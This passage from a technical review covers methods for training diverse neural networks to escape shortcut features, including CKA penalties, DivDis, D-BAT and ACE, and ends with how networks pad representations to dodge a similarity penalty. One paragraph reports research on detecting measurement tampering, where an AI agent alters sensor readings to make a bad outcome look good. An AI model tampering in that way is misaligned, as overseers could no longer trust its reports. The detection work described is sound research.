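| 13 | 0.44 | 94.61% | 95.75% | 96.03% |

The penalty led the second network to make somewhat different mistakes from the first, which made up for its slightly lower accuracy when the two voted together. Every penalised ensemble in the table beat the random one. With layer 13 penalised, two networks did as well as three ordinary ones, which averaged 95.73%.

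The gains are small, though. For five networks, the best result among the four layers is 0.19 points above the random ensemble, or about 19 more correct photographs out of 10,000. In a later comparison of different weights, the layer-13 pair reached only 95.48% at what appears to be the same λ = 1 setting, losing nearly all of its advantage. The pairs with other layers penalised scored about the same both times.

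Error consistency also falls much less than internal similarity. Networks can be almost completely dissimilar at the penalised layer and still share most of their mistakes. One possible reason is that some photographs are so hard that any competent network will get them wrong. Another is that the later layers recover much the same features in a different way.

Wald and colleagues also compared penalised networks from separate sequences and found them even less alike than a penalised network and the ordinary one it had trained against. Networks that avoid the usual solution therefore seem to reach many different ones, rather than the same second-best one. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a large ensemble, but less so for anyone hoping that the penalty will lead to one particular better solution.

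All of these tests used CIFAR's own test photographs, so they don't measure performance on shifted data. More diversity also may not always improve an ensemble. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) found in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* that rewarding diverse predictions helped ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones, though they didn't test penalties on representations.

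### Making a network use the photograph

In MNIST-CIFAR, every ordinary network relies on the handwritten digit and ignores the photograph of a car or truck below it. Yunis got a small network to use the photograph without specifying which part of the image to rely on. The method restricts which directions in the weights a new network may use, and doesn't compare representations.

A layer's weight matrix W can be written as a sum of simple parts:

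W = σ₁u₁v₁' + σ₂u₂v₂' + …

Each v is a pattern in the layer's input, the matching u is the response it produces, and σ is the strength of that response. Yunis had found earlier that removing the weaker half of these parts from a trained network hardly changes its performance, and so treats the strongest ones as the network's main features. The method then works like this:

1. Train a small fully connected network normally.
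2. For every weight matrix except the last, add the three input patterns with the largest σ to a list V.
3. Start again with new weights. At every step, remove the part of the gradient that lies along the listed patterns, by replacing the gradient G with G(I − VV'), and do the same to the weights themselves.
4. Add the new network's three strongest patterns to the list and repeat, for up to 50 rounds.

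By the fiftieth round, a hidden layer with 256 inputs has lost 147 of its 256 directions.

In the first round, the two strongest patterns in the first layer were clearly digit detectors. Later networks picked up finer and finer curves in the digits, then became sensitive to the photograph as well. Yunis's swap test confirmed the change. Ordinary networks fail when the digits are swapped but don't react when the photographs are. In late rounds, the error fell below 50% with swapped digits and reached 60% or more with swapped photographs, so the late networks were relying mostly on the photograph.

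The result shows that the same kind of network could learn to use the photograph from the same training data, without labelled counterexamples. Yunis had to treat each layer's weights as a matrix for this to work. When Yunis instead flattened them into one long vector and blocked only that direction, the networks never learned to use the photograph, probably because a vector with so many entries can avoid a few forbidden directions without changing anything important.

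A second check gives weaker support. Yunis trained linear probes to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of either five early networks or five late ones. The probes were 69.3% accurate on the late networks and 65.1% accurate on the early ones, but the uncertainty on the late figure was 3.9 points.

MNIST-CIFAR is also an unusually favourable case. The digit always occupies the same half of the image, so a pattern in the first layer's input is a pattern of digit pixels, and blocking enough of these patterns removes the digit. Grass can appear anywhere in a photograph, in any shape, so blocking a few pixel patterns may not be enough to remove it.

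### Combining the features

Yunis next tried the method on ResNet-18s trained on small versions of ImageNet photographs. To test whether the networks had learned features that are useful on other datasets, Yunis froze ten trained networks, joined their representations, and trained a linear probe on CIFAR-100, which has different photographs and 100 different classes.

| How the ten networks trained | Probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
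|---|---|
| Different seeds only (random ensemble) | 29.8% ± 0.4 |
| Avoiding earlier networks' strongest weight directions | 30.4% ± 0.3 |
| CKA penalty | 35.7% ± 0.3 |

Blocking weight directions had worked very well on MNIST-CIFAR, but here it added almost nothing to what different seeds already provide, probably because the numbering of units is arbitrary. If the first network reads grass from unit 3, the next network can avoid unit 3 by representing grass in unit 7 and reading it from there. The two directions are at right angles but carry the same information. Measured by CKA, which ignores the order of the units, the networks trained with blocked directions were about as similar to one another as members of the random ensemble.

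This led Yunis to penalise CKA directly. For each batch, the penalty is the average CKA between the new network's chosen layers and the same layers of one randomly selected earlier network. This improved on a random ensemble by 5.9 points, the best result so far for a diversity penalty on representations.

This figure is somewhat optimistic because of how Yunis chose the settings. The thesis reports the best combination of layers and λ and mentions no separate validation set, so Yunis may have chosen that combination using the same CIFAR-100 accuracy that appears in the table. With enough attempts, one combination will come out ahead by luck, whereas the random ensemble had no layers or λ to tune.

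Luck alone probably can't explain the gain, though. If Yunis tried 50 equally good settings, and their measured accuracies varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, we would expect the best to beat the average by about 0.9 points, far less than 5.9. The more serious problem is that the best setting for CIFAR-100 may not be the best for another dataset. Someone who can't test on the new data in advance would have to guess λ and the layers, and might gain less.

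To save time, Yunis also used only 10 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Telling ten classes apart takes relatively few features, so each network may leave many unlearned, and a penalty can push the next network to learn some of them. The penalty might help less with all 1,000 classes, because each network would have to learn many of those features anyway. In language modelling, a much harder task, the same penalty gave no improvement over a random ensemble.

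The table gives only the combined accuracy of ten networks, so the improvement has two possible explanations. The networks may complement one another, as intended, or the penalty may improve each network's features separately, as some other regulariser might. Testing the networks one at a time would help to distinguish these explanations, as would a control in which the frozen networks process different images from the new one. The control is worth running because, in Subramaniam and colleagues' experiment with random noise, a good part of the benefit of *matching* a reference network remained even when the reference network processed no photographs.

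The probe also learns from CIFAR-100 labels, which determine the features it uses. Similarly, a probe trained on labelled pictures of cows on sand could learn to use the animal feature if the network represented both the animal and the background. Without those labels, richer features don't solve the shortcut problem, because a classifier trained on the original pictures of cows and camels could still rely on the background.

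### Spreading networks apart all at once

Smerkous, Bai and Li (2024), in *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA*, train their networks together. They want an ensemble whose predictions are uncertain on unfamiliar inputs, and their main change is to the penalty.

CKA is the cosine of an angle φ between two networks' tables of similarities between inputs. The slope of a cosine is −sin φ, which is close to zero when the angle is small. If two networks have a CKA of 0.999, φ is about 0.045 radians and the slope is also about 0.045, while at a CKA of 0.5 the slope is 0.87. A plain CKA penalty therefore pushes hardest on networks that are already different and hardly at all on near-copies. Smerkous and colleagues replace it with an energy like the one between electric charges of the same sign:

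energy = average over pairs of 1/φˢ, with s > 0

Here the push to differ grows as the angle shrinks, so fast that it needs smoothing terms to keep it from exploding. The later layers get more weight and the first layer gets little, because early layers are normally similar across networks and forcing them apart may remove useful features.

For five ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, the average CKA fell from 0.955 in an ordinary ensemble to 0.479, but the new formula may not account for the whole drop. In experiments on handwritten digits, Smerkous and colleagues were surprised to find that plain CKA and the energy version produced networks that were about equally similar to one another, although the energy version did better at recognising unfamiliar images.

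In that task, *OOD detection*, the ensemble is given some pictures from its own classes and some that belong to none of them, and its predictions should be less certain for the second group. This differs from classifying shifted data correctly. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that the prediction is less certain for a random picture from the second group than for a random one from the first, so guessing scores 50. "Repulsion" is the energy penalty.

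| Training data | Unfamiliar pictures | Ordinary ensemble | With repulsion | With repulsion and synthetic outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 86.1 | 94.7 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 89.6 | 91.2 | 99.4 |
| TinyImageNet | House numbers | 89.8 | 92.7 | 99.3 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 81.6 |
| TinyImageNet | Textures | 69.0 | 70.7 | 90.9 |

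Repulsion alone helped in every row, by 0.5 to 8.6 points. It lowered ordinary accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-100 and had little effect on it elsewhere.

The results in the last column are much more impressive, but they are weaker evidence about diversity. For those results, Smerkous and colleagues added artificial pictures to the training, such as noise, grids and badly distorted photographs. They pushed the networks' representations of these pictures apart, but they also added a loss term that rewards uncertain predictions on them. This term could well account for most of the improvement, and they report no ensemble trained with it but without the repulsion, which would test this.

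It is also unclear how much this would help with a shortcut. A cow on sand belongs to one of the classes, so it isn't a strange picture in this sense. If one network in the ensemble relied on the animal and another on the background, their disagreement would mark the picture as doubtful but wouldn't show which class was correct. If all five networks relied on the background in different ways, they would classify the cow as a camel with high confidence.

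An earlier study, *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity* (Sheikh and Bölöni, 2020), used penalties to diversify networks trained together to estimate the value of moves in simple video games. In one game, scores were lowest when two networks were most alike as measured by CKA. The penalties improved play, but they acted on the overall size of each network's weights, rewarding groups in which the sizes were unequal. CKA is unchanged when every activation doubles, so networks could satisfy such a penalty without representing anything differently.

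### Using one of the later networks alone

The evidence is weakest for the claim that a later network is better than the first. If it were, there would be no need to run an ensemble or collect labels for a probe. On ordinary test data, later networks are usually a little worse. In Wald and colleagues' experiments, the second network of a penalised pair was 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points less accurate than its counterpart trained without the penalty. In Yunis's MNIST-CIFAR experiment, error on normal test images rose as the networks relied more on the photograph, which is harder to classify than the digit.

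On shifted data, Yunis's late networks did far better than the first one when the digits were misleading, and far worse when the photographs were misleading. Which network is better depends on which half of the image still predicts the label, and the training set contains no information about that.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* provides the most direct test of single networks, using three small memory tasks from neuroscience. In one, the network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and must keep a running total of whichever signal the cue indicates. In another, it stores whether the last pulse on each of three channels was up or down. In the third, it receives an angle, holds it through a delay, and then outputs it.

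For each task, the study trained 40 ordinary networks with different seeds and initial weight scales for comparison. In the running-total task, all 40 found the same solution. For each cue, the network's activity moves along a line and stays almost still when there is no further input, so its position on the line records the total. The study then trained one network with a penalty for resembling an ordinary one, and another with a penalty for resembling either of those two. These two penalised networks found different solutions that store information in oscillations.

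The penalty ignores the part of the activity that produces the output, because any two networks that solve the task must agree there. Excluding that part is useful more generally. In the cow and camel example with standing animals and bright ground, the exclusion would leave the animal network with no penalty, while a copy of the background network would still receive the full penalty.

The study also measures explained variance in the opposite direction from Wald and colleagues, asking how well the new network's activity predicts the old network's. Suppose the old network represents only the background, and compare it with three new ones on all four kinds of cow and camel picture:

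| New network represents | Share of new explained by old | Share of old explained by new |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 1 | 1 |
| Animal and background equally | 0.5 | 1 |
| Animal only | 0 | 0 |

In Wald and colleagues' direction, shown in the middle column, a new network counts as different if it adds the animal, even if it keeps the background. That suits someone collecting features for a probe. In the other direction, the new network doesn't count as different until it drops the background, which makes more sense for someone who wants a single network free of the shortcut. The study's stated reason for this choice is that a network could otherwise keep the old solution and lower its score by adding irrelevant activity. Every entry in the table would be 1 if measured only on the two kinds of picture in the training set.

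The ordinary networks usually performed better than the penalised ones under conditions like those in training. The results were mixed under unusual conditions. The second penalised network did moderately better than the ordinary ones on the running total and the three-channel task when the inputs were very noisy. On the angle task, the first penalised network was clearly better than the ordinary ones when the noise was high and the delay took up most of the trial, but clearly worse when the delay was short. The second never beat the ordinary networks on that task, apparently because it hadn't learned it as well.

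These are real out-of-distribution gains by individual networks, but each comes from one penalised network per task, tested over a range of noise levels and durations, so some could be due to chance. The best-performing network also varied. Someone who could test only under the training conditions would usually have chosen an ordinary network.

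## Training for different predictions and then choosing one network

Two networks can have very different representations and still classify by the same feature, so some researchers compare the networks' predictions instead. All good networks give the same labels to the training pictures, so this comparison needs other pictures. On unlabelled photographs of cows on sand, for example, the animal and background networks disagree, and a penalty can encourage this even if nobody knows which network is right:

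total loss = both networks' loss on labelled training data + λ × their agreement on unlabelled data

Two research groups proposed this at about the same time in 2022, but they measured agreement in different ways.

### Three diversity losses

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced *DivDis*. It trains a single network with several *heads*, which are small classifiers that share the earlier layers but make separate predictions. The penalty is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled pictures:

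I = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of pictures that one head labels a and the other labels b. The penalty is zero when the heads are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one head's prediction doesn't help to predict the other's. Lee and colleagues chose this penalty over rewarding disagreement because a head could disagree by reversing the other's answers, which would still rely on the same feature. A head that labels every picture a cow would also be independent of the other, so an extra term keeps each head's mix of labels close to an expected mix.

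Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, penalise agreement directly. Their method, *D-BAT*, trains one network normally, freezes it, and then trains another with this penalty, averaged over the unlabelled pictures:

−log [ p₁(cow) p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) p₂(cow) ]

If the frozen network gives a picture of a cow on sand a 99% probability of being a camel, the penalty for that picture is 3.92 if the new network does the same and 0.02 if the new network gives a 99% probability of cow.

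The new data has no labels, so D-BAT prepares for the worst case. If some network can do well on both the training data and the new data, the frozen network's error on the new data can't exceed its largest possible disagreement there with a network that fits the training data. D-BAT searches for the network that fits the training data and disagrees most with the frozen network on the new data.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, had already proposed a method that doesn't need unlabelled pictures. They train many small classifiers on features from a shared network, and penalise each pair at every training picture by

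δ = ∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h)

where h is the picture's features and ∇g is the gradient of a classifier's top score with respect to them. If one classifier responds only to animal features and another only to background features, their gradients are at right angles and δ is zero. This works even on cows on grass and camels on sand, where CKA can't separate the animal from the background, because a gradient measures how the score would change if the features changed. Two classifiers with the same predictions but different gradients at the training pictures will diverge on pictures further away. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* had a similar aim, training classifiers to extrapolate differently away from the data.

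### The original results

Teney and colleagues tested their method on a harder version of MNIST-CIFAR, in which each image contained four small pictures and any one of the four was enough to predict the label. They made four test sets, each with only one informative picture per image. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier in each collection on each test set, where guessing scores 50%.

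| Classifiers | Digit | House number | Clothing | Car or truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 that differ only by seed | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 96 with the gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained with only that picture informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

All 32 ordinary classifiers relied on the digit, while the diverse collection included classifiers that used each of the other pictures.

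Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, in which every training photograph shows a land bird on land or a waterbird on water. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using labelled photographs like those in the test set to choose the better of two independently trained networks gave only 36.0%, so choosing well doesn't help much if all the candidates rely on the background.

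The Camelyon17 task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital not included in training. DivDis reached 90.4% on it. The other methods that Lee and colleagues compared also used unlabelled images, and the best of them reached 86.7%. Pagliardini and colleagues reported 93.1% for D-BAT and 80.3% for ordinary training.

### The best loss depends on the unlabelled data

Benoit and colleagues used a two-dimensional example to show that DivDis and D-BAT succeed under different conditions. In terms of cows and camels, each picture is a point in a square, with cows on the right, camels on the left, grass at the bottom and sand at the top. The training data fill the bottom-right quadrant (cows on grass) and the top-left quadrant (camels on sand).

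Each network divides the square with a straight line through its centre. The true rule is the vertical line, which separates cows from camels. The frozen network has learned the horizontal line, which separates grass from sand. The new network's line can't cut through either training quadrant if it is to fit the training data, so it can be horizontal, vertical or any line between the two that slopes up to the right. The penalty determines which of these it learns.

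Suppose the unlabelled pictures have a spurious ratio of 0, so they are all cows on sand (top right) or camels on grass (bottom left):

- **D-BAT** penalises every agreement with the horizontal line, which labels the whole top-right quadrant camel and the whole bottom-left quadrant cow. The new network therefore has to label the top right cow and the bottom left camel. The vertical line is the only one that does this and fits the training data, so D-BAT recovers the true rule.
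- **DivDis** rejects the vertical line, because its predictions are always the opposite of the horizontal line's. Knowing one gives the other, so their mutual information is as high as possible. To be independent, the new network has to agree with the frozen one on half of each quadrant. This gives the diagonal from bottom left to top right, which labels half the cows on sand as camels.

With a spurious ratio of 0.5, the unlabelled pictures fill all four quadrants evenly:

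- **DivDis** now recovers the true rule, because the vertical and horizontal lines agree on exactly half the pictures and are independent.
- **D-BAT** still penalises every agreement, even on cows on grass, where both networks should predict cow. The only line that always disagrees with the frozen network is the horizontal one with its labels reversed, so that grass means camel. This gets every training picture wrong, but the proof assumes that both networks are completely certain, in which case a single agreement makes the penalty infinite. Less certain networks gave the same result in simulations with a large enough λ.

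| Spurious ratio of unlabelled data | Method | New network's line | Accuracy: cows on grass, camels on sand | Accuracy: cows on sand, camels on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D-BAT | vertical | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | DivDis | diagonal | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | D-BAT | horizontal, labels reversed | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | DivDis | vertical | 100% | 100% |

For a spurious ratio r between 0 and 0.5, the DivDis line makes an angle of 90° − arctan((1 − 2r)/(1 − r)) with the horizontal. At r = 0.25 this angle is about 56°, and the network classifies two-thirds of the cows on sand correctly. The proof covers a version of DivDis that trains its networks one after another. The original version trains its heads together, and in simulations it also found the true rule at r = 0.5 but not at r = 0.

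Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST-CIFAR. D-BAT worked best at a spurious ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the ratio differed from a method's best. Adjusting λ or training more networks didn't make up for this loss. It is hard to know which method suits a set of unlabelled photographs, because measuring its spurious ratio requires knowing both the shortcut and the correct labels.

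### Architecture, pretraining and the number of networks

The choice of network matters almost as much. Benoit and colleagues tried several architectures and pretraining methods on Waterbirds-CC and on Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in different visual styles. The second-best choice was 10 to 20 points less accurate than the best. No choice was best on both datasets, and the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy was never the best.

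Training more networks might compensate for this. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC for the second-best model with each method, counting only the best network in each set.

| Method | 2 networks | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |

D-BAT trains its networks in turn and keeps the earlier ones, so its score can't fall as the set grows. Its score stayed constant because none of the added networks beat the best of the original two. On Office-Home, going from three networks to five left D-BAT at 62.6% and lowered DivDis from 54.6% to 53.1%. These results differ from those of Teney and colleagues, who found that larger collections generally helped. However, their method penalises gradients, and their images had four separate features to find.

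Benoit and colleagues also proved that diversity alone doesn't guarantee a good candidate. For n unlabelled pictures, there can be 2n − 1 networks that all fit the training data, agree with one another on at most half the unlabelled pictures, and do no better than chance on them. With n = 2, take one cow on sand and one camel on grass:

| Network | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
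| A | cow | cow | 50% |
| B | camel | camel | 50% |
| C | camel | cow | 0% |

No two of these networks agree on more than one picture, but none of them labels every picture correctly. A large neural network could learn any of these labellings, so the method relies on architecture and pretraining to make sensible rules easier to learn than arbitrary ones.

The best architecture also depends on the unlabelled data. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and found two shortcuts that each predicted every training label. A fully connected network tends to learn one, and a ResNet-18 tends to learn the other. They then made two unlabelled datasets and trained D-BAT on each. In each dataset, a different shortcut always predicted the wrong group, while the other was right half the time.

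| Architecture | Unlabelled data reverse the fully connected network's shortcut | Unlabelled data reverse the ResNet's shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 89.2% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 56.7% | 77.0% |

The square predicts this. D-BAT works when the unlabelled data reverse the shortcut its frozen network has learned, and the architecture helps determine which shortcut it learns.

### Requiring disagreement on only some pictures

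In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) try to make the method less sensitive to the spurious ratio. ACE ranks the unlabelled pictures by how likely two heads are to disagree on them, then trains the heads to disagree more confidently on the top-ranked ones and ignores the rest. The user sets the minimum share of pictures on which the two rules should differ.

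In the cow example, the animal and background rules differ on half the pictures when the spurious ratio is 0.5. If the user sets the minimum disagreement at 10%, ACE can meet it with cows on sand and camels on grass, without forcing a disagreement about cows on grass. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of rules has the lowest possible loss whenever the minimum isn't too high. DivDis and D-BAT each have this property at only one spurious ratio.

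Averaged over six datasets, ACE with a minimum of 10% was the best method when the rules differed on 10% of the unlabelled inputs. With a minimum of 50%, it was best when they differed on at least half of the inputs but did badly when they differed on fewer. On the original Waterbirds, where a few training photographs break the pattern, worst-group accuracy was 70.9% for ACE with the 50% minimum, 67.7% for DivDis, 51.1% for ordinary training and 33.1% for D-BAT. ACE's lead over DivDis is small relative to the variation between runs.

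Like D-BAT, ACE can still reward the wrong kind of disagreement. If the unlabelled photographs come from a different camera, a head could classify by background on photographs from the training camera and reverse its answers on the others. It would fit the training labels and disagree with another head on the unlabelled photographs without using the animal. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a new feature.

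Counting disagreements also gives no useful gradient, so these methods use a smooth substitute. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that, for two related methods, minimising the substitute perfectly can still fail to maximise the real objective, which is to disagree on new data while agreeing on the training data. They note that D-BAT's loss has no guarantee against this either. Their corrected loss achieved a larger value of the real objective in almost 80% of their tests, but they tested it for estimating errors and detecting harmful shifts, not for training networks to avoid shortcuts. It also wouldn't solve the problem in the square at a spurious ratio of 0.5, where complete disagreement is the wrong goal.

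### Choosing among the candidates

Benoit and colleagues' results assume an *oracle* that always picks the most accurate network in the set, so the reported accuracies are upper limits on what someone choosing without the test labels would get.

The most reliable substitute for an oracle is a few labelled pictures from the new distribution. Lee and colleagues label the pictures on which the heads disagree most, then keep the head that classifies the most of them correctly. On MNIST-CIFAR, one label was enough. They needed more when they chose pictures at random, because the heads agree on many pictures. If only 5% of new pictures show an animal on an unusual background, it takes 59 random labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

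Real heads also make mistakes, so a single label can be misleading. Suppose the better of two heads is right on 80% of the pictures where they disagree. Choosing by one label then gives the worse head 20% of the time, while choosing by the majority of five labels does so about 6% of the time.

Someone with labels from the new distribution could also train on them directly. On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC (a set of celebrity portraits in which gender predicts hair colour), Lee and colleagues found that DivDis with four labels beat two methods that trained directly on 128. This makes sense because choosing between two finished classifiers takes far less information than learning a new one. The comparison slightly favours DivDis, because it also used unlabelled pictures from the new distribution and the other methods didn't.

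Human inspection doesn't require any labels from the new distribution. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. On a single MNIST-CIFAR training image, it showed that one head used the digit and the other used the photograph. Anyone who knew that the photograph was the intended feature could choose the right head. Teney and colleagues got similarly clear visualisations from input gradients.

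However, both demonstrations used images in which each feature occupies its own region. In a dataset of coloured digits, a network that uses colour and one that uses shape might highlight the same pixels. Inspection also requires someone who knows which feature should matter. This is easy to judge for cows and grass but may be hard for a medical scan.

Averaging the networks' predictions requires only running them all, but it loses much of the benefit of having a good one. Teney and colleagues compared the options using collections of 64 classifiers. They tested them on BAR, whose test photographs show activities in unfamiliar settings (such as climbing on ice instead of rock), and on PACS, whose test pictures have an unfamiliar style.

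| Dataset | Collection | Typical classifier | All averaged | Best, chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | Different seeds only | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| BAR | Gradient penalty | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| PACS | Different seeds only | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.9% |
| PACS | Gradient penalty | 82.9% | 82.5% | 84.2% |

On BAR, averaging the diverse classifiers gave more than half the gain of choosing the best one. On PACS, averaging did slightly worse than a typical classifier. Teney and colleagues say the benefit on BAR isn't universal and depends on more complex rules happening to work better there.

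The best of 64 classifiers might just be the luckiest, so Teney and colleagues took the one that did best on PACS art pictures and tested it on pictures of horses and people from another dataset, VLCS. It scored 79.7 on a measure where guessing gives 50, while the best classifier from the ordinary collection scored 74.6, so at least some of the first classifier's advantage was not due to luck.

*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) proposes a compromise between choosing one network and averaging the whole ensemble. It gives more weight to the networks that do well on a few labelled examples from the new task, without retraining any of them.

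Knowledge of the task can sometimes replace labels in choosing between heads. Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on language models that detect *measurement tampering*, where an AI agent alters sensor readings to make a bad outcome look good. In these tests, the agent never tampered when the outcome was good, so when the two heads disagree, the one that predicts a bad outcome should be right. The best method, which looks for sensors that contradict each other, beat ACE on both datasets. ACE came within one point of it on one dataset and beat the simple baselines on the other.

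Choosing λ and deciding when to stop training raise the same problem. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary held-out data was a good basis for choosing DivDis's settings on the original Waterbirds. Daniels and colleagues found that this did not hold when the shortcut predicted every training label. For ACE, they instead add the loss on unlabelled data to the ordinary validation loss, and this total closely tracked test accuracy. The total can be used to select a good pair of heads, but not to determine which head is the intended one.

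### When the new conditions can't be sampled

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all need unlabelled pictures in which the shortcut sometimes fails. The obvious place to collect them is where the network will be used, but that may not be possible if the network has to work in a hospital that hasn't opened yet or in rare emergencies.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested whether other unlabelled data would also work. For the two datasets that pair a digit with a second picture, they used pictures of classes that don't appear in the task, such as frogs and cats in place of cars and trucks. For Camelyon17, they used images from a different hospital.

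| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data from the test distribution | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

With the substitute data, D-BAT kept 86% of its gain on digits and clothing, 66% on Camelyon17 and 34% on digits and vehicles. On Office-Home, it made almost no difference to a single network with either kind of data. The results suggest that unlabelled data don't have to match the new conditions exactly, as long as they contain the features in new combinations. A farmer with no photographs of cows on beaches might get some of the benefit by using photographs of other animals on grass and sand.

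If no such photographs exist, one could generate them. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) uses an image generator to create pictures with new combinations of features, and trains the members of an ensemble to disagree on them. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) instead encourages disagreement on training examples that are hard for the ensemble. This could help if the training set contains a few photographs of cows on sand, but probably not if it contains none.

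Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty needs only the training pictures. But in Lee and colleagues' implementation, it reached 33.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC, no better than the ordinary ensemble's 34.8%. Lee and colleagues used only two classifiers, though, while Teney and colleagues typically used dozens.

Another approach is to train one network to do well under the worst of many plausible conditions, instead of training several and choosing one. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) does this when there are very few unlabelled examples from the new distribution. It reports higher accuracy than ordinary training, by 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA, but only 6.6% on coloured digits. The result depends on whether the plausible conditions include some in which the shortcut fails.

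Engineers who control the training environment can search for such conditions deliberately. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents that learn by trial and error and may pursue a proxy instead of the intended goal. An adversary keeps changing the training situations to find those where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. These tend to include situations where the proxy and the goal conflict. This removes the need to choose a network afterwards, but it requires a simulator that can produce those situations and score them correctly.

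No training method can reliably find the intended rule without extra information. Teney and colleagues point out that the BAR training photographs and labels could equally well be used to teach a network to recognise places instead of activities. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a similar point formally for agents, when two possible goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training.

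A diverse set of networks can still be useful before anyone knows which one is right, because their disagreements show which inputs are ambiguous. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on unfamiliar pictures. Ordinary ensembles often gave one class a probability above 0.9, while D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 0.7. The D-BAT ensembles were slightly less accurate on the familiar classes, at 91.2% compared with 92%.

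A system with such a set of networks could ask a person whenever they disagree, and the answers would also help show which network to trust. This works only if a person is available and the decision can wait.

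## How networks satisfy a similarity penalty without changing what they compute

A penalty on representations acts on a score calculated from a network's hidden activations, whereas a penalty on predictions acts on its outputs. Many different patterns of hidden activation can produce the same outputs, so the easiest way for training to lower the representation penalty may be to change activations that the later layers ignore.

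### Padding a representation

Take four training pictures: a standing cow and a lying cow on grass, then a standing camel and a lying camel on sand. A reference network relies on the background, so its only column is s = (1, 1, −1, −1). A new network represents the background in the same way, but it also represents the animal's pose, j = (1, −1, 1, −1), three times as strongly. Its columns are s and 3j. If X is the reference's table and Y the new network's:

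- X'Y = (4, 0), so ||X'Y||² = 16
- ||X'X|| = 4
- ||Y'Y|| = √(4² + 36²) ≈ 36.2
- CKA = 16 / (4 × 36.2) ≈ 0.11

If the new network's final layer gives the first column a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, its output is the same as the reference's on every picture. An exact copy of the reference would have a CKA of 1, but padding k times as strong as s gives a CKA of 1/√(1 + k⁴), which is 0.01 at k = 10.

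The table shows what a diversity penalty of λ × CKA does with four possible networks.

| New network represents | CKA on training pictures | Penalty | Label for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 1 | λ | camel |
| Animal | 1 | λ | cow |
| Background, and pose at triple strength | 0.11 | 0.11λ | camel |
| Animal, and pose at triple strength | 0.11 | 0.11λ | cow |

On these pictures, classifying by the animal instead of the background does not reduce the penalty. Adding the pose to the representation removes most of it, whichever feature the network uses to classify.

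The study of recurrent networks measured how much of the reference the new network can predict. This measure would catch the padding, because the padded copy still scores 1. But a network could get around it in a middle layer. Suppose the layer's columns are j and js = (1, −1, −1, 1). Neither column is correlated with s, so CKA, CCA and explained variance are all zero. But s is 1 when the two columns agree and −1 when they differ, so a later layer can recover it with two ReLU units. Padding is probably more common, because it only requires the network to strengthen a feature it doesn't need, whereas the network would have to learn this encoding.

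### When similarity reflects function

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much hidden representations can vary in two-layer linear networks, where the output is W₂W₁x. They sorted the networks that minimise training error into four types, according to what else each minimises.

| What the network also minimises | Similarities between inputs in the hidden layer |
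|---|---|
| Nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Size of the overall map, W₂W₁ | almost arbitrary |
| Size of the hidden activations and output weights | fixed by the training data |
| Size of both weight matrices | fixed by the training data |

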